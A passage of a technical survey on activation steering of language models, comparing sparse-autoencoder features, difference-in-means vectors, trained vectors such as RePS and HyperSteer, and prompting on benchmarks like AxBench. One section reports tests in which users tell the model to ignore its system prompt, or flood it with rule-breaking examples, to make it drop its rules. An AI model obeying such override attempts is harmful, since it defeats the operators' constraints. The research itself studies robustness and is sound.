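When the researchers replaced the neighbours with random features from the pool, the success rate on toxicity in Gemma 2 2B fell by 2 to 6 points. The choice of neighbours therefore matters, but they may not be parts of the same concept. A feature for anger had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with its neighbour for profanity, while a feature for differing values in relationships had a similarity of 0.44 with its neighbour for programming errors.

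Liu and colleagues also compared these methods with a plain difference in means. With neighbours included, the best SAE method outperformed the difference in means on five of the six combinations of model and task. On the sixth, the context task on Gemma 2 2B, the difference in means reached 60.3 per cent and the best SAE method 60.1 per cent.

### Removing noise from a contrast vector

Researchers can also use an SAE to correct a vector made from contrast pairs. For example, averaging left exclamation marks as a confound in the vector for polite letters, and researchers could use an SAE feature for exclamation marks to remove it.

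*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) applies this idea to vectors from linear probes and differences in means. It treats the vector as a mixture of the concept and random noise from the dataset, and uses an SAE to separate them. Adding this step raised steering success rates on a series of abstract concepts. The method still needs the labelled texts used to compute the original vector.

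*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) adds features as well as removing them:

v' = α₁·v − α₂·v_noise + α₃·v_useful

Here v is a difference in means, v_noise combines the features that look irrelevant, and v_useful combines relevant features that the example texts missed. The three coefficients weight these vectors. The method classifies features as noise or useful from their written explanations, so it can fail in the same way as choosing the "primary" feature by its description.

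*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes earlier work on GPT-2-XL in which only some of a steering vector's features seemed relevant to the behaviour, and removing the others sometimes improved steering. But the paper warns that applying an SAE directly to a steering vector to find its features can give misleading results.

An SAE's encoder cannot fully decompose the difference between activations on positive and negative texts, because its ReLU removes negative values. Suppose a feature for love has an activation of 3 on the positive texts and 0 on the negative ones, and a feature for hate has the reverse. The difference should contain +3 of love and −3 of hate, but the encoder cannot return the −3. Subtraction also removes the offset shared by all activations, which the encoder learned to expect. Encoding each text's activations first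 and then subtracting the resulting feature activations avoids both problems.

*Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) introduces SRE, a method that runs an existing SAE on pairs of prompts that differ in the target attribute and keeps the features whose activations differ consistently. During generation, SRE strengthens the features that go with the attribute and suppresses those that go against it. In tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, SRE steered several attributes at once better than existing methods did, and it worked best in middle layers. SRE needs paired prompts for every attribute but does not retrain the SAE.

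### Measuring a vector's effects and solving for a better one

In SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), Chalnev and colleagues steer the model, let it write, and use the SAE to measure which features are active on the resulting text, rather than assuming that a decoder vector produces its own feature.

1. Add a steering vector x at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and generate many short completions.
2. Run these texts back through the model to layer 12 and compute their average SAE code.
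3. Subtract the average code of unsteered completions. The result, y, shows how much more or less active each of the 16,384 features became.
4. Repeat this for 50,000 steering vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE.
5. Fit a matrix M and a vector b by gradient descent so that xM + b predicts y.

Each column of M belongs to one feature. The predicted effect of x on feature j is x · M_j + b_j, so among vectors of length 1, the one that points along M_j has the largest predicted effect. The steering vector is

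s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

rescaled to length 1. The subtracted term counteracts b, the effects that the fit predicts for every steering vector. To make the model write months, s might point towards features that are active just before a month, instead of the feature that is active on the month itself.

The formula does not explicitly keep other features unchanged. Chalnev and colleagues tried the standard method for doing that, which uses the pseudoinverse of M, but the average score was 0.12 instead of 0.36. They think M already accounts for side effects because they had scaled every training vector to worsen the model's predictions by the same amount. A vector that disturbs many features reaches that amount at a lower strength, so its measured effect on the target is smaller.

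Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA) reuses the fitted M and b but takes its target from contrast texts. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) average the SAE codes over the desired texts and subtract the average over the undesired texts. They discard features that are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens and those that respond mainly to the marker at the start of a text. From the rest, they keep the features with the largest positive and negative differences. Substituting this combination for feature j gives the steering vector.

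Soo and colleagues compared four methods on nine targets, including anger, weddings, London and writing in French. GPT-4o-mini rated how well completions of "I think" met the target and how coherent they were. The researchers rescaled both ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, average | Gemma 2 9B, average | Gemma 2 2B, London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.220 | 0.273 | 0.033 |
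| SAE decoder vector | 0.140 | 0.227 | 0.004 |
| SAE-TS | 0.365 | 0.347 | 0.557 |
| FGAA | 0.470 | 0.398 | 0.519 |

The decoder vector did worst on average in both models, and it almost never worked for London. SAE-TS used the same feature and got the best result for London, so the SAE had represented the concept, but its decoder vector was the wrong vector to add.

FGAA's advantage over contrast pairs was smaller in the larger model. FGAA had the best score on eight of nine targets in the 2-billion-weight model but on only four in the 9-billion-weight model, where the difference in means scored best on anger, Christianity and conspiracy theories. Soo and colleagues tuned the number of features FGAA keeps, a setting the other methods do not have.

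Part of the gain from SAE-TS may come from how the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores text. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with only the term that SAE-TS subtracts, the coherence score was higher than the unsteered model's. Nearly every completion contained a proper noun, and they suspect that GPT-4o-mini may rate such text as more coherent.

### How much supervision returns

SAEs seemed to offer steering vectors without labelled examples. The table shows what each method needs once the SAE exists.

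| Method | Labelled texts for a new behaviour | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Output score | None | A forward pass for each candidate feature |
| Change in C | None | Two forward passes per feature and steering tests on several subsets |
| Neighbour selection | Positive and negative texts | A search for the number of features and neighbours |
| Denoised concept vectors | Positive and negative texts | Training a probe, if the vector comes from one |
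| SRE | Paired prompts | Running the SAE on the pairs |
| SAE-TS | None | Measuring 50,000 vectors and fitting M and b, once per layer |
| FGAA | Positive and negative texts | The same fit, and a search for the number of features |

Four of the seven methods need contrasting texts for each behaviour, so the user still has to collect examples. Since one subtraction would turn those examples into a difference-in-means vector, adding an SAE is worthwhile only if it gives a better vector. FGAA's vectors are better on average, while selecting neighbours usually adds little to an existing SAE method.

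SAE-TS and FGAA also require more gradient descent after the SAE has been trained, to fit the matrix M. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, M has about 38 million entries. One fit covers every feature in the dictionary, so a new target needs no further training, but steering at another layer requires new measurements and a new fit.

The output score and SAE-TS remove the need for labelled texts only if the dictionary has a suitable feature. The SAE that Chalnev and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B had no feature specific to London, so they manually combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

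## How the methods compare on the same tests

Soo and colleagues tested four steering methods on nine targets, and many earlier comparisons were about as small. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford, directly compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on hundreds of concepts.

### Concepts, tasks and scores

AxBench takes its concepts from the Gemma Scope dictionaries, in four sets of 500, one for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each concept is the written description of a feature, for example "terms related to apple trees". Because the SAE has a feature for every concept, gaps in the dictionary can't lower its score, but a misleading description can.

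Each concept comes with 144 training examples, which consist of an instruction and a response. Half of the responses include the concept.

The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method scores texts for the presence of a concept. The result is the probability that it scores a text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In steering, the model has to work the concept into its answers to everyday instructions.

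The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings from 0 to 2 that Arad and colleagues also used, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

In one example from Jørgensen and Hansen, with a feature for alcohol turned up, Gemma 2 9B correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against heavy drinking. The answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 1.5. In another, with a feature for China turned up, the model recommended sights in Beijing when asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

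A method with a low average can therefore still give some good answers. If 13 per cent of a method's answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, its average would be about 0.2.

This score depends heavily on steering strength, so the researchers choose a separate coefficient for each concept. They try several on five instructions, keep the best one and test it on five others.

### Prompting came first and SAEs last

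For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt that tells the model to include the concept. When *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated this, the prompts averaged 93 tokens and scored 1.079 on Gemma 2 9B, almost the same as the original 1.075. These prompts are a much more realistic baseline than the single word "weddings" that Turner and colleagues used.

The table shows the average steering scores at layer 20.

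| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.714 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with low-rank adapters like those Zou and colleagues used in LoRRA. LoReFT learns a low-rank change to the activations at the prompt's tokens, without changing the model's weights.

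ReFT-r1, which the benchmark's creators introduced, learns one vector per concept. In outline, gradient descent looks for the v that minimises

−Σ log p(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_(i−1), h + c·v)

where x is an instruction, y a response that includes the concept, and y_i its i-th token. Subramani and colleagues used nearly the same objective to make a model repeat one sentence. Here the vector has to fit responses to dozens of different instructions, so it can't succeed by storing one of them. The same vector also serves for detection, through its dot product with the activations.

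*AxBench* concludes that steering remains "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning. According to its subtitle, even simple baselines outperform SAEs, but on the smaller model the difference in means beat the SAE by only 0.027 points, and both scored badly. The gap between the difference in means and ReFT-r1, which trains its vector, was much larger. ReFT-r1 scored two to three times as high, although both methods learn from labelled examples and add a single vector to the residual stream. This is some of the clearest evidence that optimisation can produce a better steering vector.

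The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, while SAE features again did poorly. A direction can therefore detect a concept well but steer towards it poorly, as Zou and colleagues had found with a linear probe.

GPT-4o-mini writes the benchmark's steering prompts and training responses and also judges the results, which might favour prompting and trained vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen checked the judge in a small trial with Danish students. The students gave somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini did on some of the measures, but the trial showed no clear sign that GPT-4o-mini favoured particular methods. They also found answers that the judge seemed to have marked wrongly. In one case, a model steered towards Spain wrote a code example in Spanish and got 0 for the concept.

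### Training a better vector

Some of the same researchers then tried to close the gap with prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which trains a vector on pairs of responses to the same instruction. One response, y⁺, includes the concept, and the other, y, is an ordinary answer. With |y| for the length of a response in tokens, RePS computes

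Δ = (β/|y⁺|) · log p(y⁺ | x, steered) − (1/|y|) · log p(y | x, steered)

and adjusts the vector to make Δ large. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds y⁺ very improbable. A second term trains the same vector for suppression. It removes the part of the activation that points along the vector and rewards the model for preferring the ordinary answer.

The table compares prompting with three ways of training a single steering vector. The last two columns are for Gemma 3 models, which the researchers tested on 100 concepts with longer answers.

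| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| BiPO vector | 0.173 | 0.217 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Vector trained only to predict y⁺ | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

In all four columns, the RePS vector reached 82 or 83 per cent of the prompting score, but the choice of layer could change this considerably. At layer 10 of the 2-billion-parameter model, the vector scored 0.756 and prompting scored 0.698. At layer 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model, the vector scored 0.624 and prompting scored 1.072.

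Much of the improvement over ReFT-r1 seems to come from careful training rather than the new objective. On Gemma 2 9B, the vector trained only to predict y⁺ scored 0.788, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1. On Gemma 3 12B, RePS scored only 0.011 higher than this simpler objective. Wu and colleagues varied the coefficient at random during training, which made training more stable. They also tried 72 combinations of settings for each objective and type of intervention on the Gemma 2 models, and 168 on the Gemma 3 models.

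BiPO, an earlier method that also uses pairs of responses, scored below the difference in means on Gemma 2 9B. Wu and colleagues suspect that it fails on AxBench because it keeps the steered model close to the original one. The original model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question, so staying close to it makes such an answer harder to produce.

Steering had its clearest advantage when users tried to override an instruction, because a user can tell the model to disregard a written instruction but not an added vector. Wu and colleagues first used prompts and vectors to keep a concept out of the answers, and prompting worked better, scoring 1.297 against 1.035 for the RePS vector on Gemma 3 12B. They then tried to stop the model from following 20 simple rules, such as including a telephone number, while the user told it to ignore the system prompt.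 In this test the vector scored 0.870 and the prompt 0.427. On Gemma 3 27B, the scores were 0.734 and 0.275.

Even this advantage depended on where the instruction was placed. In another attack, where the prompt contained many example exchanges that broke the rule, the vector did much better than an instruction placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it.

### Writing a vector from a description

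A RePS vector needs a new training run for each concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a second network, called a hypernetwork, which can then generate a steering vector for a new concept from only a description of the desired behaviour. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of Gemma with some of its later layers removed, and is trained on about 16,000 concepts from AxBench.

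The best version also takes the model's activations on the user's prompt as input, so it produces a different vector for each prompt. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored 1.091 on concepts from its training set, slightly above prompting at 1.075. On 500 concepts that were not in the training set, it scored 0.934, while prompting scored 1.091. That was still higher than the 0.630 scored by ReFT-r1, which needs a separate training run for each concept.

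Most of that advantage came from adapting the vector to the prompt. A version given only the description, which produced one fixed vector per concept, scored 0.633 on new concepts, about the same as ReFT-r1. Zou and colleagues' contrast vector likewise worked much better than a fixed reading vector. This may be because a vector that suits one question can be wrong for another.

Sun and colleagues found that performance on new concepts rose by roughly the same amount each time they multiplied the number of training concepts by a given factor. Training the hypernetwork takes far more computation than training one vector, but for many concepts it takes less in total than training each vector separately.

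*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) varies the intervention from token to token. Its method learns to imitate the changes that a steering prompt makes to the activations. The paper reports the best scores so far at layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models, above prompting and several kinds of LoRA. On IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as answering only in lower case, prompting still scored higher. Combining the two improved accuracy over prompting alone but made the text less coherent in some models.

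Activation steering can match a written instruction on AxBench, provided that we fit the intervention by gradient descent and let it change with the text. But the method that shows this learns from prompts, so we can't use it to determine whether steering produces behaviour that prompts don't.

### A reply in defence of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because its feature descriptions were poor. In their May 2026 reply, they name features using eleven sites from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". The eleven sites cover subjects from cooking to law.

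1. Run Gemma 2 9B and its SAE on the posts and record which features are active on which tokens.
2. Treat each feature as a detector for each tag. The feature predicts the tag if it is active on more than a chosen share of the post's tokens.
3. Score how well these predictions match the real tags, with a correction for how common each tag is.
4. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.
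5. Steer with each feature at 20 different strengths, and choose the best strength for each pair separately.

On several of the sites, these features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. The researchers also tested 100 random features using their Neuronpedia descriptions and got scores close to the low ones in AxBench, so the improvement came from the researchers' procedure and not from a more favorable set-up.

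The rise evidently came from stronger features as well as clearer names, because the features that the procedure selected still steered better than random ones when their Neuronpedia descriptions were restored. Filtering by output score contributed only modestly.

They also tried to avoid fitting the method to its test by tuning its settings on seven sites at layer 32, then applying the same settings to four other sites and to layer 17.

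However, this test includes only concepts for which the search had already found a good feature. If a user wants to steer towards beekeeping, it may not be among the 50 best pairs. The result shows that strong SAE features exist and that labelled text can help to find them, but not whether an SAE can steer towards a concept that somebody else has chosen.

The tags also seem to have been easier concepts. Prompting scored higher on them than it had on AxBench, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than a typical machine-written description. Prompting still scored higher than the features overall, but the features nearly matched it on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from answers that were less fluent or ignored the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a form of "controlled damage" to the model.

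LoRA is also a modest target. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B it scored 0.602 in AxBench, behind both LoReFT and ReFT-r1.

They partly attribute AxBench's low SAE scores to its using the same coefficient for every feature. This appears to be mistaken, because AxBench also chose the coefficient separately for each concept. However, AxBench chose it using five instructions, while they used fifteen at a time and averaged over many splits, which is more reliable. Their method failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with features from Llama Scope, so their result may depend on the model or the SAE dictionary.

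### One SAE feature against a difference in means

AxBench tests whether a steered model mentions a given topic. In October 2025, Xie instead compared SAE features with differences in means on format and reasoning. To choose a feature, Xie ran the model on prompts with and without an instruction and kept features that were among the most active only when the instruction was present. Xie computed the difference in means from the same pairs of prompts.

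Neither the difference in means nor SAE features did better on all the IFEval instructions. Without any written instruction, steering with the difference in means made the chat version of Gemma 2 9B produce valid JSON 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 43.9 per cent for the best SAE feature. Writing the word "JSON" at the end of the prompt gave 67.1 per cent. For text in capitals, an SAE feature reached 81.6 per cent, compared with 65.5 for the difference in means and 70.1 for a written instruction. For lower case, the two kinds of steering reached 92.2 and 95.6 per cent, compared with 80.0 for a written instruction.

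The description of the feature that produced capitals is about rules and conditions in user agreements, so searching the descriptions for "upper case" would not have found it. When the task was to include a particular word, almost the same features were active with and without the instruction, so comparing them revealed no feature to steer with.

The reasoning tests used school mathematics problems and the base versions of Gemma 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained the right number anywhere.

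| | GSM8K, 2B | GSM8K, 9B | SVAMP, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.4 | 64.7 |
| Difference in means | 13.0 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) added to the prompt | 16.4 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| SAE feature | 18.9 | 52.2 | 70.8 |
| "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) added to the prompt | 18.4 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3 | 69.7 | 80.6 |

Xie writes in the abstract that SAEs outperform differences in means on mathematical reasoning. They did on most of the tests, but on GSM8K with the larger model, the difference in means scored 6.5 points higher. On SVAMP, the difference in means made the same model perform worse than it did without steering.

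The words that the vectors added matter more than which vector performed better. The difference in means made the smaller model begin its answers with "If" and the larger one with "First", and putting those words in the prompt worked about as well. The SAE features had equivalent words of their own. Both kinds of vector therefore seem to have started the model on a step-by-step answer that it could already write, which a single word could also do. Eight worked examples did much better than any of the vectors or single words.

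### Trained vectors on Gemini

Nearly all of these tests use small open models. At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tested trained steering vectors on a large commercial model, Gemini 1.5, and reported in 2025 that the result was "largely negative".

One team used BiPO, which it calls BiDPO, because contrastive activation addition had worked on Gemini 1.0 but apparently not on 1.5. The team trained a vector on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA so that adding it made correct answers more probable and subtracting it made them less probable.

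On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and LoRA raised it by 17.8. Putting the same 256 questions in the prompt as worked examples raised it by only 4 points, from 74.6 to 78.8 per cent. A team inside Google that tried both a steered model and one with a system prompt strongly preferred the steered model.

After Google updated Gemini 1.5, the vector still raised accuracy by as much as before, from 75 to 92.6 per cent. But worked examples in the prompt now reached 95 per cent, and LoRA did at least as well. The team inside Google changed its mind and strongly preferred the system prompt. The vector also slightly worsened the model's free-form answers, which it had previously improved.

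Stronger prompting removed steering's advantage, at least on the main test. The vector's multiple-choice gain had not shrunk, but the newer model learned far more from examples in its prompt. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the model's first version had been unusually bad at learning from examples, and that noticing this earlier would have saved them a lot of time. Steering can therefore appear better than prompting because a particular model version responds poorly to prompts.

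They also found that the labels were reversed in a second test, which had seemed to confirm that the vector improved truthfulness in general. The vector had actually made the model choose wrong answers more often. Even the remaining gain is hard to interpret, because TruthfulQA has flaws and a vector could capture shortcuts in the test instead of truthfulness.

BiPO did badly on AxBench and well on TruthfulQA. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour may hurt performance when the task is to work a concept such as apple trees into every answer, but not when it is to choose between two plausible answers. A ranking from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how the same methods will do on a different kind of task.

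### Broad and narrow targets

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (March 2026) compares steering with prompting on three models. The tests cover personality, sentiment and features of language, with targets at three levels from general to specific. At the most general level, steering matched prompting and sometimes beat it. As the targets became more specific, steering fell further behind, while prompting worked about equally well at every level.

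A prompt can spell out a detailed request in words, whereas a single vector has to represent it with one direction. This difference may explain part of prompting's lead on AxBench, where most concepts are narrow. It would also fit the results of Panickssery and colleagues, whose vectors for broad behaviours such as corrigibility often beat a short system prompt.

Among the steering methods, RePS consistently beat differences in means and principal components, but it trailed prompting overall. Adding examples to the prompt improved prompting's results further. The main methods thus ranked in the same order as in AxBench, on a different set of tasks.

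Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because chat models are trained to follow instructions. That objection matters for judging what a vector reveals about a model's activations, but for someone who only wants to change the model's behavior, the training is a reason to write a prompt.

### What each method costs

Wu (2025) points out in *On representation steering* that prompting, like steering, takes little memory and computation, which is a reason people often give for recommending steering. The model has to store keys and values for the prompt's tokens, and later tokens have to attend to them. But a 93-token steering prompt takes up only about 2 per cent of a 4,096-token context. Wu estimates that even a 400-token prompt adds well under 1 per cent to the computation once the context reaches a few thousand tokens.

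A steering vector needs even less, but the difference rarely matters in practice, and someone has to store the vector and build it into the software that runs the model. The earlier steps, such as collecting examples, training something or searching for a setting that works, take more resources. The table lists what each method requires for these steps, along with its strongest result.

| Method | Labelled data for a new concept | Where gradient descent enters | Work for a new concept | Extra cost while generating | Best evidence |
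|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None, or a few examples | Nowhere | Writing a prompt | A longer context | 1.075 on AxBench with Gemma 2 9B |
| ActAdd | One contrast pair | Nowhere | Two forward passes and a search for wording, layer and coefficient | One addition at the start of the prompt | Made wedding text more probable in GPT-2-XL and barely changed other text |
| Difference in means | From a few to hundreds of contrast pairs | Nowhere | A forward pass per text and a search for layer and coefficient | One addition per token | 97.6 per cent valid JSON without an instruction |
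| Contrast vector (Zou and colleagues) | None, only two opposite instructions | Nowhere | Writing the instructions | More than three times the usual computation | Raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 18.1 points in a 13-billion-weight model |
| SAE feature | None, or labelled texts to find the feature | Once, to train the dictionary | A search for a feature and a coefficient | One addition per token, plus the encoder if clamping | Close to LoRA on concepts with a well-matched feature |
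| ReFT-r1 or RePS vector | Dozens of responses with the concept | Anew for each concept | A training run and a search for settings | One addition per token | 0.892 on AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, and better than prompts when users override instructions |
| HyperSteer | None, only a description | Once, on about 16,000 concepts | Writing the description | A run of the second network for each prompt | 0.934 on AxBench concepts it had not seen |
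| LoRA | Dozens to hundreds of examples | Anew for each concept | A training run | None once merged into the weights | At least 95 per cent on TruthfulQA with Gemini 1.5 |

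## Strength, reliability and side effects

Nearly every steering method in that comparison needs a coefficient. If it is too small, the output hardly changes, and if it is too large, the vector overwhelms the prompt's information in the residual stream and the text becomes incoherent. The width of the usable range depends on the model, the vector and the prompt.

### Between no effect and nonsense

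Suppose a steering vector is at right angles to the activation h, and let r be the length of c·v divided by the length of h. The cosine similarity between the activation before and after steering is then

1 / √(1 + r²)

When a steering vector is orthogonal to an activation and r times as long, the cosine similarity between the original and steered activations is 0.89 at r = 0.5, so the activation mostly keeps its original direction. The similarity falls to 0.71 at r = 1 and 0.32 at r = 3. ActAdd vectors can be nearly ten times as long as the activations they are added to, but they change only the first few positions. Adding a vector at every position leaves the model no unmodified positions to attend to.

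An imitation of Golden Gate Claude shows the limits of steering in one open model. Its makers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct obsessed with the Eiffel Tower. They searched Neuronpedia and found one clear Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15, about halfway through the model. They scaled its decoder vector to length 1, added it with a range of coefficients on 50 prompts, and used a language model to rate the responses on the three AxBench criteria of concept, instruction and fluency.

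Activations at layer 15 of this model have a typical length of about 15. With coefficients well below half of that, the model answered normally and did not mention the tower. It began to mention the tower at around half, where the ratings for instruction and fluency also dropped abruptly. With larger coefficients, it stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings such as "E E E E E".

The usable range of coefficients also depended on the prompt. At a coefficient of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked "Who are you?", but showed no obvious effect when asked for business ideas. At 11, it clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower in its business ideas, but answered "Who are you?" with repetitive gibberish.

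Anthropic clamped the bridge feature in Claude to 10 times its highest activation on the training data. For the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama, whose highest activation was 4.77, the same multiple would be about 48, three times the typical length of an activation at that layer. Coefficients above 20 nearly always produced gibberish in Llama, and the experimenters could not explain why Claude stayed coherent under so much stronger steering. Multiples of a feature's highest activation evidently don't carry over from one model to another. The typical length of the activations is probably a better starting point when searching for a coefficient.

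At the best coefficient, ratings over 400 prompts averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. An answer with exactly these ratings would score 1.00 overall, but the actual overall score was 0.44 because the answers that mentioned the tower were often not the fluent ones. The unsteered model scored 1.67 with a system prompt to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response.

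Sampling less randomly and penalizing repeated tokens made the steered text more fluent. Steering with two or eight Eiffel Tower features from several layers at once improved the score only slightly. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which compares prompting with a feature-steering tool from the company Goodfire, likewise identifies incoherent text as a major obstacle to practical use.

### The same vector on different inputs

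Most of the results so far are averages over many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of steering on each input separately. They tested Contrastive Activation Addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 chat model.

For each question they computed

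m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the score that the model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. They computed m at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's "steerability". A slope of 1 means that raising the coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds of the behaviour by about 2.7. A negative slope means that the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

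The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative. In some datasets, including the one on preference for immediate reward, the questions fell into two clusters, although Panickssery and colleagues had steered that preference successfully on average.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour in the training data, but the corrigibility vector still worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when the matching answer was A. In some datasets, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" accounted for much of the variation, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

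They also applied the vectors under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly stayed easy to steer under these prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the average effect was smaller. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for users, who usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

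Steerability was similar in the two models (a rank correlation of 0.77), and Tan and colleagues concluded that it depends mostly on the dataset, though two models are little evidence for that. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, and found that many did not improve under steering and some got worse. Their three methods included function vectors and DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers, but not the difference in means. Their results therefore don't directly contradict the finding about Contrastive Activation Addition, but they show that success on a few models is weak evidence that a method works in general.

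Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause. On 36 of these datasets, steering Llama 2 moved about a third of all test questions the wrong way. The share ranged from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst. Two properties of the training activations predicted where a dataset would fall:

- **Agreement:** the cosine similarity between the difference within each pair and the average difference. When the pairs pointed in similar directions, the average vector had a larger effect and misfired less often.
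- **Separation:** the distance d′ between positive and negative activations along the steering vector, which Hundia and colleagues later used to choose a layer.

Both can be computed before steering, so they give an early warning with little computation. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models released in 2023 and early 2024, and none of these studies counted misfires in longer answers.

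### A wrong vector or a wrong operation

Steering can fail because the vector points in a poor direction, in which case another vector would have worked. It may also fail because different inputs need different changes, so no fixed vector works for all of them.

For a small change, steering shifts m by approximately

c · (g · v)

where g is the gradient of m with respect to the activation, meaning the direction in which m rises fastest for that input. The layers after the intervention are non-linear, so g differs between inputs. Steering misfires wherever g·v is negative. The table gives three inputs and two possible vectors.

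| Input | g | Effect of v = (0, 1) | Effect of v = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | −0.5 | 1 |
| C | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 |

If only A and B occur, (0, 1) is the wrong vector, and (1, 0) works for both. But A and C have opposite gradients, so any vector that helps A harms C by the same amount. The only remedy is to treat the two inputs differently.

The clearest evidence that poor vectors can weaken steering comes from AxBench. On Gemma 2 9B, the trained RePS vector scored far higher than the difference in means, although both methods add one fixed vector at the same layer. Most of the gap must therefore have come from the vector or from how carefully the researchers set its strength. HyperSteer did much better on new concepts when it could adapt the vector to the prompt, which is evidence that using a fixed vector also limits steering.

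The cause of the misfires on multiple-choice questions is less certain. Braun and colleagues made vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Vectors made from different kinds of prompt for the same behaviour sometimes had a cosine similarity of only 0.07, yet all seven kinds worked about equally well on average and worked poorly on the same datasets. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a fixed shift is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly.

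The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. All seven vectors were differences in means, so low agreement between pairs could also mean that another fixed vector would work better than the average. A direct test would be to train a vector on the same questions and count how many still moved the wrong way.

### Side effects of SAE features

A vector that has the intended effect on every input can still change other things. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet that relate to social bias or political views, varying the "steering factor", which sets the coefficient, from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on a test of medical questions changed little between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The limits were about the same for all the features. If these factors are in the same units as those in the earlier clamping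 experiments, the Golden Gate setting of 10 was well outside the range where accuracy held up.

Even within the safe range, steering affected more than its target. The table shows the percentages Anthropic reports for steering factors from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Related measure | Less related measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias rose by 10 per cent | Age bias rose by 13 per cent |
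| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50 per cent | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6 per cent |
| Concern about immigration | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9 per cent | Not given |

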